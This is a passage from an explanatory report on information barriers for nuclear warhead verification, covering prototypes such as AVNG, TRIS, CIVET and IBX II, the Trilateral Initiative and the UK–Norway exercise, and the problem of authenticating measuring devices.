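These rules came from engineering experience. An American working group met in February 1999 to agree on requirements for information barriers and the main elements of their design (Fuller, 2012, *The Functional Requirements and Design Basis for Information Barriers*). Two decades later, in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues wrote that the field still followed rules of thumb and that they knew of no underlying theory to take it further. A designer could therefore follow every rule in the table without knowing how much protection the barrier gives.

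The same rules can apply to things other than plutonium. *Information Barrier Technology Applied to Less Restrictive Environments* (MacArthur, Langner and Hypes, 2004) proposed the same arrangement for airport body scanners, which would report suspicious objects without showing anyone the image. It also suggested the arrangement for commercial testing, where a regulator could confirm that a tablet contains enough of an ingredient without learning the manufacturer's formula.

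### Sandia's two computers and a steel plate

The AVNG puts a barrier around fairly standard laboratory instruments. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, made the protected part much smaller by sealing two small computers in a stainless-steel case. It called this a trusted processor and used it in two portable systems, TRADS and TRIS.

According to Mitchell and Tolk (2000), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System*, TRADS, which tests attributes, had to run on batteries and measure complete nuclear weapons. A neutron multiplicity counter has to enclose the item, so one for a complete weapon would be very large and expensive. They instead mounted a single germanium detector on a cart. It always measures for 10 minutes, at the same height and the same distance from the centre of the item.

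This convenience weakened the mass test. TRADS calculates the smallest amount of plutonium that could produce the observed spectrum. The estimate is close for thin pieces, such as a plate containing 375 grams of plutonium-239, which TRADS put at about 330 grams. For the solid ball mentioned earlier, it was far too low. Mitchell and Tolk accept that the parties might have to set a threshold far below the actual mass in return for a system that can inspect an item of any size.

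The trusted processor has two computers. The "red" computer collects and analyses the secret data, while the "black" computer handles the keypad and display. A steel plate between them blocks radio signals and carries heat away from the chips. The software is stored in read-only memory, as in the AVNG.

TRIS uses the same arrangement to compare templates. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes how its two computers communicate through pinholes in the plate, using pairs of light emitters and detectors. When the operator presses a key, the black side sends the red side a whole number that stands for a function. When the red side has a result, it sends back another number, and the black side displays the stock message for that number. A fault on the red side that produced the wrong number should, at worst, put the wrong message on the screen.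 Only three exchanges contain anything besides these numbers. They are for checking software or passing a public key, and they take place before the red side measures an item or reads secret data.

To make a template, TRIS measures the reference item with a sodium iodide detector, which is less precise than germanium. It subtracts the background and combines the spectrum into 17 broad energy channels. When it measures a later item, it takes the difference from the template in each channel and compares it with the difference that one would expect from measurement error and normal variation between items. The reduced chi-square, which summarises the result, is roughly

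χ² ≈ average of (difference ÷ expected uncertainty)²

If χ² is below 4, the item matches. An item that differed by 1.5 times the expected uncertainty in every channel would score 2.25 and pass, while one that differed by 2.5 times would score 6.25 and fail. The tolerances depend on what each channel measures. Seager's 2007 presentation, *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, lists a tolerance of 20% for a channel that contains an americium peak, because the amount of americium in plutonium varies, and only 1% for the channel with a strong uranium-238 peak.

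TRIS also partly answers the question of who should keep a template. The host and the inspector each supply a random number, and the trusted processor uses both to generate a private key, which it uses to sign the template. Neither side can work out the key from its own number, and the key disappears when the power goes off. Checking the signature with the matching public key, which both sides may know, later confirms that nobody has altered the template. The host can therefore keep the secret template, and the inspector can still verify that it is the same one. The signature does not prove that the item used to make the template was a real warhead.

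In the first version of TRIS, the analyser that sorts the gamma rays by energy was a modified commercial product outside the steel case. Seager and colleagues planned to replace it with a simpler board inside. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* identifies the external analyser as a security weakness, along with a logic chip whose contents the software check did not cover. These flaws matter because the system was meant to earn an inspector's trust, and the external analyser supplied all the data that the trusted processor used.

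The basic arrangement has lasted. *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007) describes how the Russian weapons institute VNIITF evaluated Sandia's trusted processor and then began developing its own. Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024) kept the separation between red (classified) and black (unclassified) in *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*. Another Sandia team, Padilla, Siefert and colleagues, has tried putting an information barrier on commercial equipment. This shortens development, but commercial products contain many functions that an inspection does not need.

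### CIVET and the virtues of an obsolete computer

CIVET, which came out of Sastre's proposal at Brookhaven, relies more on making the computer easy to understand. Sastre wanted a nearly obsolete machine, because a cheap copy of an old IBM computer probably contained no commercial secrets and both countries could take it apart. He suggested buying many identical circuit boards at the start as replacements.

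In Sastre's design, the two governments would negotiate and test the software together. At the inspection, the host would load it from floppy disks and then hand the disks to the inspectors, who could take them home and check them. The machine would have no program in read-only memory, so nothing could override the program on the disks. The AVNG instead has its software permanently fixed in the machine, which protects it from later changes but leaves the inspector without a copy to take home unless the parties arrange one.

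In the early 1990s, Brookhaven built CIVET with a germanium detector and a custom circuit board. Vanier and colleagues write that the board has an Intel 80186 processor, a 1980s design, and no operating system. All its memory is on four removable cards. One holds the program, another holds security data from the inspector, and a third holds the host's secret template. The fourth is the working memory, which loses its contents without power.

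As the processor reads each instruction, a circuit checks it against a code on the inspector's card and stops the program if the two don't match. The same card holds the data needed to unscramble the template, so the host has custody of the template but the machine cannot read it without the card.

The check on the instructions is better at catching accidents than sabotage. Each 16-bit instruction word has a code of at most eight bits, so on average at least 256 of the 65,536 possible words share each code. A saboteur who knew the checking method could look for harmful instructions that pass. The two sides therefore also need to prepare their own program cards from the agreed source code and compare them byte by byte, as Vanier and colleagues recommend.

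The Russian reviewers, led by the automation institute VNIIA, liked CIVET's simple hardware, detailed documentation and lack of an operating system. By contrast, two American prototypes used commercial gamma-ray analysers with many logic and memory components that someone would have to check. But CIVET's programmers used commercial compilers and software libraries for which the reviewers had no description, so an inspector could read every line Brookhaven wrote and still not know everything the machine ran. The reviewers also wanted to study how to protect the system from electromagnetic and ionising radiation.

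According to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (1999), the American energy and defence departments sponsored exercises in which CIVET checked warheads and their components. These were American exercises, so they did not show how well CIVET would work in an inspection with a rival state.

### Control of the room and custody of the machine

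An information barrier protects only the data inside the machine. MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues (1998), in *Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information*, warn that the best possible barrier is useless if anyone can bring an uncontrolled radiation detector into the inspection area. Even a film badge, which workers wear to record their radiation dose, is a risk because it measures radiation from the secret item.

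The host therefore has to control what inspectors carry. Whiteson and MacArthur expect inspectors to declare everything they bring, change clothes, accept searches and remain under continuous supervision. The VNIIA reviewers would have both sides wear special clothing and would check glasses, rings and hearing aids. Whiteson and MacArthur consider such rules for people the least reliable safeguards, but a shielded cabinet cannot replace them.

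The inspector also needs some control of the room. A host could swap the item before the measurement, or irradiate the detector from behind a wall or under the floor. To prevent this, the VNIIA reviewers want inspectors to watch while the host positions the item and closes the shield. They also want background measurements before and during the test to reveal a hidden source. Whiteson and MacArthur put the equipment under dual control and allow maintenance only when both sides are present. This could be difficult at a busy storage site. The 1998 requirements assumed that weapon cores would arrive continuously and that the host would process some of them with no inspector there.

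Sastre's proposal also depends on who has the machine before and after the inspection. The host keeps it beforehand and can take it apart to look for hidden transmitters, since a leak would give away the weapon design immediately and permanently. The inspector takes it home afterwards to look for signs of cheating. Sastre thought that discovering a false result a few days late would probably do little harm. The order of custody reverses when the two sides swap roles for the next inspection.

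The weak point in this schedule is the handover after the measurement, when the host has to give a rival state a machine that has just measured a nuclear warhead and trust that nothing secret remains in it. MacArthur and colleagues warn that detectors and processors may become classified after measuring a secret item, and stay classified after the item has gone. They recommend making as many parts as possible reversible, so that they become unclassified again once the secret material has left. However, they were unsure whether a completely reversible system was possible in a trilateral inspection. If it is not, the inspectors cannot take the whole machine home and can only make the checks that the host allows on site.

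## What the Trilateral, US–Russian and UK–Norway systems showed when built

Between 1997 and 2009, engineers built working versions of these designs several times, usually to show to people from another country. In the first demonstration, at a Trilateral Initiative workshop in December 1997, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California ran a neutron multiplicity counter and a germanium detector with only software to hide the data. Langner, Landry and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Measurement Systems Prototypes and Equipment in the United States*, call the barrier of that time a "fledgling" concept. Over the next year, the three parties adopted the measurement method and agreed that it needed a stronger barrier.

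### The prototypes of 1999 and 2000

Los Alamos and Livermore then built a prototype that tested the three Trilateral attributes behind a physical barrier. Its audience in June 1999 included Russian and IAEA experts (MacArthur, *Information Barriers*, 2000). To prompt discussion, the builders tried different solutions in one machine. The neutron side ran the IAEA's standard software on a Windows desktop computer. The gamma side ran a minimal program on a small computer with MS-DOS, a much simpler operating system, and all its software took up about as much space as a floppy disk holds.

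White reports that the United States had not certified this prototype for secret items and that nobody had authenticated it. The neutron counter could hold only a one-gallon drum. But the machine gave the experts something concrete to discuss, and by spring 2000 they had provisionally agreed on technical requirements for a system that inspectors could use.

The next prototype measured a real component of an American nuclear weapon while a Russian delegation watched. Los Alamos, Livermore and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built it for the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration, held at Los Alamos from 14 to 17 August 2000. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US defence department, sponsored the work. The demonstration was formally separate from the Trilateral Initiative, although many of the same American and Russian experts took part.

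The operators began in open mode with two unclassified samples. One was a lopsided array of plutonium metal plates with a high share of plutonium-240, and the other was 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. Each should fail some of the six tests. The operators then switched to secure mode and measured the weapon component. Afterwards they let the Russian delegation choose one of the two samples to measure again in secure mode, and the delegation chose the oxide. Because oxide should produce at least one red light, this measurement would have exposed a machine rigged to show only green in secure mode. Finally, the operators showed that the machine shut down if someone tried to breach the barrier.

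White, who works at Livermore, calls the demonstration very successful, but the evidence is better for the first of its two aims. That aim was to show that a machine could measure a secret component without revealing anything secret, and American security officials were satisfied enough to certify the machine for use at the site. The organisers also wanted to convince the Russians that an inspecting party could fully authenticate such a machine. They documented it as if Russian specialists were going to authenticate it, but the Russians only watched the measurements and examined the equipment on a visit, which is too little to establish that a suspicious inspector could trust it.

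MacArthur mentions one more showing, in November 2000, at a workshop on a US–Russian agreement to end plutonium production for weapons.

### Faults that appeared only in secure mode

These two prototypes developed the intermittent faults mentioned earlier. Engineers would normally attach a monitor and watch the data until the fault came back, but they could attach one to these machines only in open mode, when the machines worked correctly. The change to secure mode may have contributed to the faults, since the shielded doors are closed and the intrusion sensors armed in that mode, and a badly fitting door or an oversensitive sensor would cause trouble only then.

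Langner, Landry and colleagues conclude that troubleshooting behind an information barrier "can be very difficult". They add that the demonstration machines had to work only briefly, while a machine at a storage site such as Mayak would have to work for much longer. In their view, the designers had to solve this problem before anyone deployed a system.

In a real inspection, such a fault would also create a dispute. If the machine stops or shows an unexpected red light, the inspector cannot tell whether the item failed or the machine did. Inspectors could suspect an honest host because of a loose wire, and a dishonest host could blame a failed inspection on faulty equipment.

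The designers suggested letting only the host read error codes, but the inspector would then depend on the host's explanation of a fault just when the host might have a reason to lie. The two sides could instead replace a suspect part without diagnosing the fault. That works if the fault is permanent, but if it is intermittent, they could not be sure the new part had fixed it.

### Why the Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002

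The Trilateral Initiative began in 1996, at Russia's suggestion, as a study of whether the IAEA could monitor surplus weapons material without learning its secrets. In September 2002 the American and Russian leadership declared that the study had fulfilled its mandate. They announced that their experts would soon discuss further work with the IAEA, but according to Mayhew's *Verification Is Possible*, the three parties never met in that format again.

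Mayhew considers the loss of political will the main reason. He also lists three practical questions the parties had not settled: authentication, cost and irreversibility.

Authentication was difficult because each side wanted to examine the equipment alone. If the IAEA supplied a machine, the United States or Russia would test it by undisclosed methods, might reject it without giving a reason, and might not return it. If that country accepted the machine, the IAEA would have to make sure nobody had altered it during those tests. The parties agreed in principle to design, build and test the equipment together, but the Initiative ended before they could do so.

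The cost was uncertain but not obviously too high. One unofficial estimate put the whole arrangement at $10 million a year, including equipment and inspectors. The parties never agreed on an official figure or decided who would pay.

The parties could not agree on irreversibility, meaning what would assure the IAEA that material would never return to weapons after the measurement. The draft agreement would have kept material under monitoring until, for example, it was too dilute to use in any nuclear activity. The parties had also developed a method only for plutonium, so verification of surplus weapons uranium would have had to wait.

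Mayhew thinks the parties could probably have resolved all three questions with more time. This is plausible for cost and irreversibility, which were matters for negotiation, but seems optimistic for authentication, which specialists still describe as an open problem more than twenty years later. Even so, the technical difficulties do not explain why the Initiative stopped when it did. American and Russian laboratories continued to work on the AVNG afterwards with US funding, which the United States would hardly have provided if the experts had concluded that the idea did not work.

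However, a government that wanted to begin inspections in 2002 would have had no usable machine, only a specification and two American prototypes that the other side had not authenticated. The political decision ended the Initiative before anyone could find out whether the technical work would have succeeded in time.

### The AVNG at Sarov

VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons institute in Sarov, built the AVNG with American money. Smith and MacArthur (2019), in *AVNG*, point out that VNIIEF relied more on software to control access to information than the American machines did, and that it put the equipment in a shielded room instead of a set of shielded boxes. The barrier was otherwise similar to the American ones. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, attributes the similarity mainly to both countries having the same information to protect.

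In *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG Measurement System*, Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues explain that more than a hundred signal lines connected the AVNG's control computers to the rest of the machine. With so many lines, control electronics built from individual components were unreliable, so the engineers switched to a family of ready-made modules that all use the same standard software. This made the machine more reliable, but it also gave inspectors more software to check that was written outside the AVNG team.

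VNIIEF demonstrated the complete system over three days in June 2009. The machine and the plutonium were in a secure area, so the American observers sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site. They followed the measurements by telephone in the mornings and watched a video of them in the afternoons, with Russian experts there to answer questions.

Kondratov, Livke and colleagues describe in *AVNG System Demonstration* (2010) how the Americans checked that the video was genuine. Each morning they handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's video. They also telephoned requests, such as for the staff to smile and wave at the camera, and once chose which plutonium source the operators would measure next. These checks made it hard to prepare a video in advance. The camera could not show what was inside a sealed container, so for that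 the Americans relied on Russian certificates and on the seals that the staff checked during the demonstration.

VNIIEF had made four plutonium sources for the test. Their containers had grooves in the sides, which optical sensors recognised as the sign of an unclassified item. The machine would enter open mode only if the sensors recognised this sign. To simulate a secret item, the staff filled in a groove.

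The table lists the measurements and the attributes that each item should pass, given a mass threshold of 2 kilograms and a plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 ratio below 0.1.

| Day | Item | Mode | Attributes it should pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.07 | Open | Presence, ratio |
| 1 | 3.5 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.07 | Open | Presence, ratio, mass |
| 2 | 1 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.25 | Open | Presence |
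| 2 | An "imitator" with californium-252 and europium | Open | None |
| 2 | 1 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.07 | Open | Presence, ratio |
| 3 | 1 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.25 | Open | Presence |
| 3 | The same item with its groove filled in | Secure | Presence |

Kondratov and colleagues report that the lights were correct every time. The imitator was a good choice because it emitted neutrons and a wide range of gamma rays but contained no plutonium, so the machine had to detect plutonium, not just radioactivity.

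But seven correct results are too few to estimate the error rate well. A machine that was wrong a third of the time would still get seven right in a row about 6% of the time. The items were also easy to classify. The lighter ones had half the required mass, the heavy one had nearly twice as much, and the ratios were well away from 0.1. The fourth source, with 2 kilograms of plutonium and a ratio of 0.10, was exactly at both thresholds, but the operators did not measure it in the seven runs. *Reference material manufacture and certification for the AVNG* and *Testing the AVNG* (2010) describe earlier tests with sources of this kind. According to *Testing the AVNG*, the builders checked the thresholds and both modes before the demonstration.

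The only measurement in secure mode used an item that should fail two of the three tests, so the American observers never saw the AVNG give three green lights in the mode a treaty would use. They also saw no secret item.

The staff spent the rest of the third day testing the safety systems. They opened the electronics room in secure mode, opened the neutron counter during a measurement, pressed the emergency stop and switched off the power at the circuit breaker. Each time, the computers shut down and the power went off. The staff also tried to calibrate the machine on an empty container, and the calibration failed, as it should have.

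White adds that the AVNG was certified for use at the Russian facility. This and the American certification in 2000 are the best evidence that an information barrier can satisfy a host, because two rival nuclear powers each accepted one on their own territory. However, each country's own laboratories built the machine it accepted.

Luke, who works at Livermore, concludes that adversaries can design a measurement system together, but that the AVNG took much too long. The experts met twice a year in the early stages and held monthly conference calls, but he thinks they should have communicated more. Many of them left over the years, which caused delays, and he attributes other delays to budgets and policymakers. The partners were less adversarial than parties to a treaty might be. The Americans were paying for the machine, and VNIIEF had to demonstrate it to complete the contract, so both had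 good reason to want it to work.

### Commercial parts, then custom ones

While VNIIEF worked on the AVNG, Los Alamos built the Next Generation Attribute Measurement System between 2005 and 2008. It tested plutonium's isotopic ratio, mass and age. The designers wanted to find out how much of such a system they could buy commercially. They reasoned that a commercial manufacturer would have no motive to rig its products, and that thousands of customers would already have found the faults.

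The machine ran Windows XP and two commercial analysis programs. These programs were designed for a human operator, so the engineers wrote a script that imitated a keyboard and mouse. The software took up about 400 megabytes on a disc, nearly 300 times the capacity of a floppy disk, which the earlier programs would have filled.

*Third-Generation Attribute Measurement System Conceptual Design Report* (Dale, DeSimone and colleagues, 2009) lists the problems with using commercial equipment. The engineers had to remove features that weakened security, after which the products were no longer strictly commercial. Manufacturers assemble some radiation equipment only when they receive an order, so they know the customer and might guess the purpose. An inspector might have to examine everything in detail anyway, and a complicated commercial product is harder to examine than a simple custom one. White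 concludes that commercial equipment made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate.

Some parts of the machine became simpler. A single 8-bit microcontroller, a very basic chip, replaced the general-purpose computer that had compared results with thresholds in earlier American systems. The engineers also removed the battery-powered clock. The age test needs the current date, which they got from two weak radioactive sources attached to the gamma detector. One contained lead-210, which loses half its activity in about 22 years, and the other americium-241, which loses less than 4% in that time. The ratio of their activities shows how many years have passed, but it changes far too slowly to show the time of day, so it would be hard to write hidden code that used it as a signal that an inspection had begun.

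Los Alamos tested the machine with a wide range of plutonium sources. Its engineers calculated an 82.5% chance that the machine would run for ten years without needing a replacement part. If ten such machines were in use and failed independently, the chance that at least one would need a new part in that time would be about 85%, so a treaty would need agreed rules for repairs.

Dale and colleagues went back to custom electronics for the third-generation design, with only the functions the measurement needed. They replaced the large neutron counter, which typically costs at least $250,000, with smaller slabs that inspectors could transport more easily. They also planned to have two independent teams attack the design, one for the host and one for the inspector.

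They dropped open mode. Inspectors would instead test the machine by measuring known sources and looking at the same lights they would see in an inspection. This makes the machine simpler and removes the differences between modes that made the early faults puzzling. But nobody can look at the raw data inside the assembled machine, even with harmless material, so a fault might be harder to diagnose.

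The 2009 design focused on plutonium, although Dale and colleagues said the approach would suit other nuclear materials. By July 2012, White expected the third-generation system to test more attributes and undergo more rigorous authentication. A warhead may also contain uranium and explosives, which a test for plutonium alone does not cover. Another system, MAMS, includes tests for the presence and enrichment of uranium and for the presence and mass of high explosive.

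### The UK–Norway barrier

Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits Britain from helping it acquire them. The two countries nevertheless began designing an information barrier together in 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes the project as the first attempt by a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state to collaborate on this kind of research.

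The UK and Norway built two prototypes from their joint design. AWE built one in Britain, and two Norwegian research institutes built the other. Each had a germanium detector and a battery-powered electronic unit, and was light enough to carry into the field. The software compared the gamma-ray energies with those of the declared material. A green light meant the material was present, and a red light meant it was absent or there was too little of it. The unit then deleted the data.

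To avoid revealing anything about real weapons, the partners used cobalt-60 in place of plutonium. This made the measurement much easier, because cobalt-60 has two strong gamma-ray peaks that are far apart, at 1,173 and 1,332 keV, while a test for weapons-grade plutonium has to separate weaker peaks only a few keV apart. The prototypes did not test isotopic ratio or mass.

The partners swapped roles to try the barrier in an exercise in Norway. Norway played Torland, a nuclear-weapon state that was dismantling one of its ten remaining "Odin" bombs. Britain played Luvania, a state without nuclear weapons that had accepted an invitation to inspect the process. The inspectors made a preliminary visit in December 2008 and monitored the dismantlement in June 2009. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that specialises in verification, observed the exercise independently.

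The staff took the bomb apart over several days, moving its core from one sealed container to another. The inspectors used the barrier four times and got a green light each time. They checked the other containers with ordinary radiation detectors, which needed no barrier because those containers were supposed to hold no radioactive material.

Every container the partners tested with the barrier held the cobalt, so the four green lights show that the prototypes worked outside a laboratory, but not that they would detect a fake. The partners had tested both prototypes beforehand, but nobody authenticated the equipment during the exercise, and the host supplied all of it.

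Other weaknesses involved people and buildings. Inspectors sometimes outnumbered host staff, and some could have taken measurements unsupervised. In a real weapons plant, such measurements could defeat the barrier. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found the vehicles almost impossible to seal. The shrouds that the host had put over sensitive tools could also have hidden radioactive sources or shielded containers. Norway and the United Kingdom also warn that individually harmless answers can reveal a secret when an inspector combines them. They suggest that a host agree to requests only in principle until it has seen all of them.

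Both teams still reported high confidence that they had met their obligations. This is not very strong evidence, because the two countries are allies and neither had a real secret at stake. The report acknowledges "obvious weaknesses" in the technology and procedures, and notes that the teams became friendlier as the exercise went on.

The most important finding was that none of the inspectors' methods could confirm that the object was an Odin bomb. The barrier could show that an item had the declared radiation signature, and the seals could show that it was still the same item several days later, but neither could show that it had been a weapon to begin with. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the initialization problem. Template systems have the same problem with the "golden warhead".

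Better electronics would not close this gap. The partners planned to add tests for the material's grade and mass, but a mass test needs a declared mass, which the host may be unwilling to give. The inspectors also asked for documents about the bomb's history, but these had limited value unless measurements supported them. The partners concluded that a state without nuclear weapons could help track a warhead through dismantlement. They were unsure what it could contribute to establishing that the warhead was real.

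The design also partly addressed the problem of handing over a machine that has measured something secret, because inspectors might still be able to examine every module except the one that had processed the data. But the prototypes had measured only cobalt, so no host had to decide whether to let a rival take home equipment that had been next to a warhead.

### Real warheads and a rival inspector

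No two rival states have used an information barrier routinely on real warheads under a treaty. The tests of CIVET and TRIS on real weapons or components were American exercises. The Russian delegation in 2000 watched the measurement of a single component, and no treaty obligations depended on the result.

Routine use would put much more strain on the equipment than the demonstrations at Los Alamos and Sarov, which lasted four days and three days. If a store held 10,000 containers and one machine measured eight a day, at about an hour each, the job would take 1,250 working days, or about five years, even if the machine never broke down. The host would have many opportunities to alter the machine in that time, and it might have a real reason to cheat.

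## How each side checks the measuring device

Before an inspection, the two sides can take turns examining the machine, but whoever had it last could have altered it. An inspector would most want to open the machine and look for a rigged circuit after the inspection, but the host will not let it leave then because it has measured a secret item.

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) give two criteria for a successful measuring device. The host must accept its use near classified items, and the inspector must have high confidence in its answer, which could require direct access to the device after the inspection. They report that no system has met both criteria in thirty years of research. The certifications at Los Alamos and Sarov satisfied only the host.

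Researchers have also paid more attention to the host's worries than to the inspector's. Göttsche and Kirchner wrote in 2014 that, as far as they knew, most technical work had aimed to keep warhead designs secret. They wanted more work on what the inspector would need.

### Shared designs and known samples

The two sides can start by designing the machine together, so that engineers from both sides know what each component is for and either side can reject a part it doesn't understand. The AVNG and the UK–Norway barrier show that this is possible, though slow. But whoever builds or stores the machine can still depart from the agreed drawings.

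They can also publish the design. Britain and Norway did this for a later prototype, designed to determine the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. Kütt and Glaser report that anyone can download its software and circuit diagrams. According to Göttsche and Kirchner, the software gave fairly satisfactory ratios in tests, with some bias. Publication lets specialists anywhere look for mistakes, including those from states without nuclear weapons. It does not establish that the machine in the room matches the published design, and the published material may not cover everything inside. Kütt and Glaser say their own first barrier had open software but a proprietary processor and circuit board.

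Testing the device on known samples checks the actual machine. Yan and Glaser see this as an advantage of attribute systems, because inspectors can test them on an unclassified standard without anyone having to store secret data. The test is strongest when the inspector picks the sample and some samples are supposed to fail, as when the Russian delegation chose the oxide in 2000. But even many such tests would not catch hidden code that runs only when the device measures a real warhead.

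A pulse simulator allows a wider range of tests by feeding artificial pulses into the electronics in place of the detector's. For example, the two sides could simulate an item just under the mass threshold, for which they may have no harmless sample. However, the simulator bypasses the detector, and someone has to check the simulator too. The most useful test would faithfully imitate a real warhead's pulses, but the host would have to treat the imitation as classified.

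### Choosing among identical copies

Because a used machine cannot leave, the host supplies several identical machines, and the inspector randomly picks one for the inspection and others to take home and dismantle. The host has no reason to keep those others, since they have never been near a secret item.

Yan and Glaser report that the builders of the Next Generation Attribute Measurement System combined random selection with "blind-buying", buying parts without letting the seller know what they are for. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, suggest a version in which the inspector supplies the equipment. The host may take apart all but two copies, and both sides use the remaining pair interchangeably.

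Suppose a cheat has altered k of n copies, and the other side examines m of them at random. The chance of finding at least one altered copy is

P = 1 − C(n − k, m) ÷ C(n, m)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the fraction is the chance that every examined copy is clean. If the cheat alters only one copy, the formula reduces to m ÷ n. With ten copies in Engel and Danagoulian's scheme, the host examines eight and has an 80% chance of finding a single altered copy. If two copies are altered, the host misses both only if they are the two it doesn't examine. The probability of that is 1 in 45, so the host finds at least one of them 98% of the time.

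The chances for 20 copies are as follows:

| Copies altered | 5 examined | 10 examined | 18 examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 45% | 76% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 81% | 98% | 100% |

A cheat succeeds only if the other side detects no altered copies and the copy used is an altered one. With one altered copy among 20, the chance of success is 5%, however many copies the other side examines. If it examines 18, altering a second copy cuts that chance to about 0.5%. If it examines only five, altering three copies raises the chance to 8%, with a 60% risk of getting caught.

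The protection grows with each inspection. If a state altered one of 20 copies for each of five inspections, and 18 copies were examined each time, it would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of never being caught.

In practice both sides want copies of the device to examine, the host to look for leaks and the inspector to look for rigging. If neither accepts a copy that the other has had alone, they have to divide the copies between them. If each side examines nine of 20 copies, its chance of finding a single altered copy is 45%, compared with 90% if it examined all 18. The method is also expensive for large equipment. If a neutron counter costs $250,000 and examination destroys it, dismantling 18 of them costs $4.5 million.

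All these figures assume that the examiner will recognise an altered copy. If the examiner has only a 10% chance of recognising one, the 90% in the table falls to 9%. The cheat could also alter every copy in the same way, or hide the flaw in a chip that they all contain. The copies would then match, and choosing among them at random wouldn't help unless someone could find the flaw without comparing copies.

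### Who said there is no accepted method

Cankaya quotes a statement that there is not yet an accepted way to prove an electronic system free of vulnerabilities, and uses it to argue that AI inspectors should not wait for a chip that both sides trust. He credits the quote only to "one review", but the links in that passage suggest that it comes from *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016).

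That article is a proposal for a new way of checking warheads, not a review. The method's selling point is that it protects the data without relying on electronics or software, so its authors had an interest in stressing how hard electronics are to trust. Later papers from the same group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) make similar claims. In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, for example, the MIT team doubts that anyone will ever satisfactorily prove that an electronic barrier has no hidden functions. Danagoulian is an author of both this paper and the original proposal.

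The claim still seems right. Kütt and Glaser, who work on electronic barriers themselves, say there is no viable system because of a lack of trust in the electronics. The conventional machines shown at Los Alamos and in Norway did not solve the problem, since nobody from the inspecting side authenticated them. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues made the same point about digital chips in May 2026, in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*.

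The check is difficult partly because the inspector needs proof that the device has no hidden functions. A test can reveal a hidden function, but if it finds none, the inspector may have looked in the wrong place. Someone can manipulate hardware even below the level of its transistors, as Philippe and d'Errico point out in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (2020).

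The statement is about proof, but inspectors may accept less than that. An examination that finds most alterations, combined with random selection, would make cheating risky. An examiner can check a larger share of a machine's parts when it has fewer of them, so several groups have tried to build much simpler machines.

### A barrier on an Apple IIe

Princeton University's Information Barrier Experimental (IBX) exists in two very different versions. The first, from 2015, used a single-board computer called the Red Pitaya. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) explains that the board digitises detector pulses so quickly that the builders needed few components between the detector and the finished spectrum. The only other electronics were a high-voltage supply. Having so few parts made the device cheap and easy to assemble, but the board ran Linux on an 866 MHz processor, which is far too complex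 for an inspector to check.

Kütt and Glaser built the second version, IBX II, around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with millions in processors from the early 1990s and billions in today's.

They give two main reasons for trusting such an old chip. It can do so little that hiding a useful back door in it would be extremely difficult, and its manufacturer in the 1970s could hardly have planned to defeat an information barrier that nobody had yet designed. Enthusiasts have also photographed the chip in detail, worked out its complete circuit and rebuilt it from individual transistors, so an examiner would know what to look for.

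IBX II compares templates. Each gamma ray that the detector registers produces a voltage pulse, and a custom card in the Apple measures the height of the pulse. The processor sorts the pulses by height into 256 channels. After 262,144 pulses, it merges the channels into 12 broad bins and compares them with the template:

χ² = sum over the 12 bins of (M − T)² ÷ T

M is the measured count in a bin and T is the template's count. If the bins were equal, each would hold about 22,000 counts, and chance alone would typically shift a bin by about 150. Shifts of that size across twelve bins give a χ² of about 12. Kütt and Glaser provisionally set the limit at 100. A single bin that was 7% off would exceed that limit.

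In a test, the machine measured a cobalt-60 source 150 times, then another 150 times with a weak caesium-137 source added. The two sets of scores were clearly separate. At the count rate expected in a real inspection, one measurement would take two to three minutes. The machine's spectra were essentially as good as those of a modern system with the same kind of detector. Its program takes up about 4,000 bytes.

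The test is good evidence that a very old computer can do the job. It is weaker evidence about whether the machine would catch a carefully designed fake, because it used small laboratory sources instead of weapons material.

The argument from age also applies only if the chip in the socket dates from the period, which is uncertain because a manufacturer still produces the 6502. Kütt and Glaser suggest dating the components or comparing them with the known circuit under an X-ray microscope. Some of the other parts are modern, including the two cards they built for the detector. One card contains a ready-made high-voltage module, which they say they could replace with separate parts.

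They are also considering putting the program and the template on punched cards, so that people could see what the machine stores. A punched card would be easier to check than a memory chip, but the template card would still hold a secret, and the two sides would have to guard it.

### Counting to the same number everywhere

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) ask whether such a proof is possible for the statement "this object is a nuclear weapon". The year before, Glaser, Barak and Goldston had proposed the Princeton template method mentioned earlier in *Nature*, which compares an inspected item with a reference warhead without showing the inspector an image of either.

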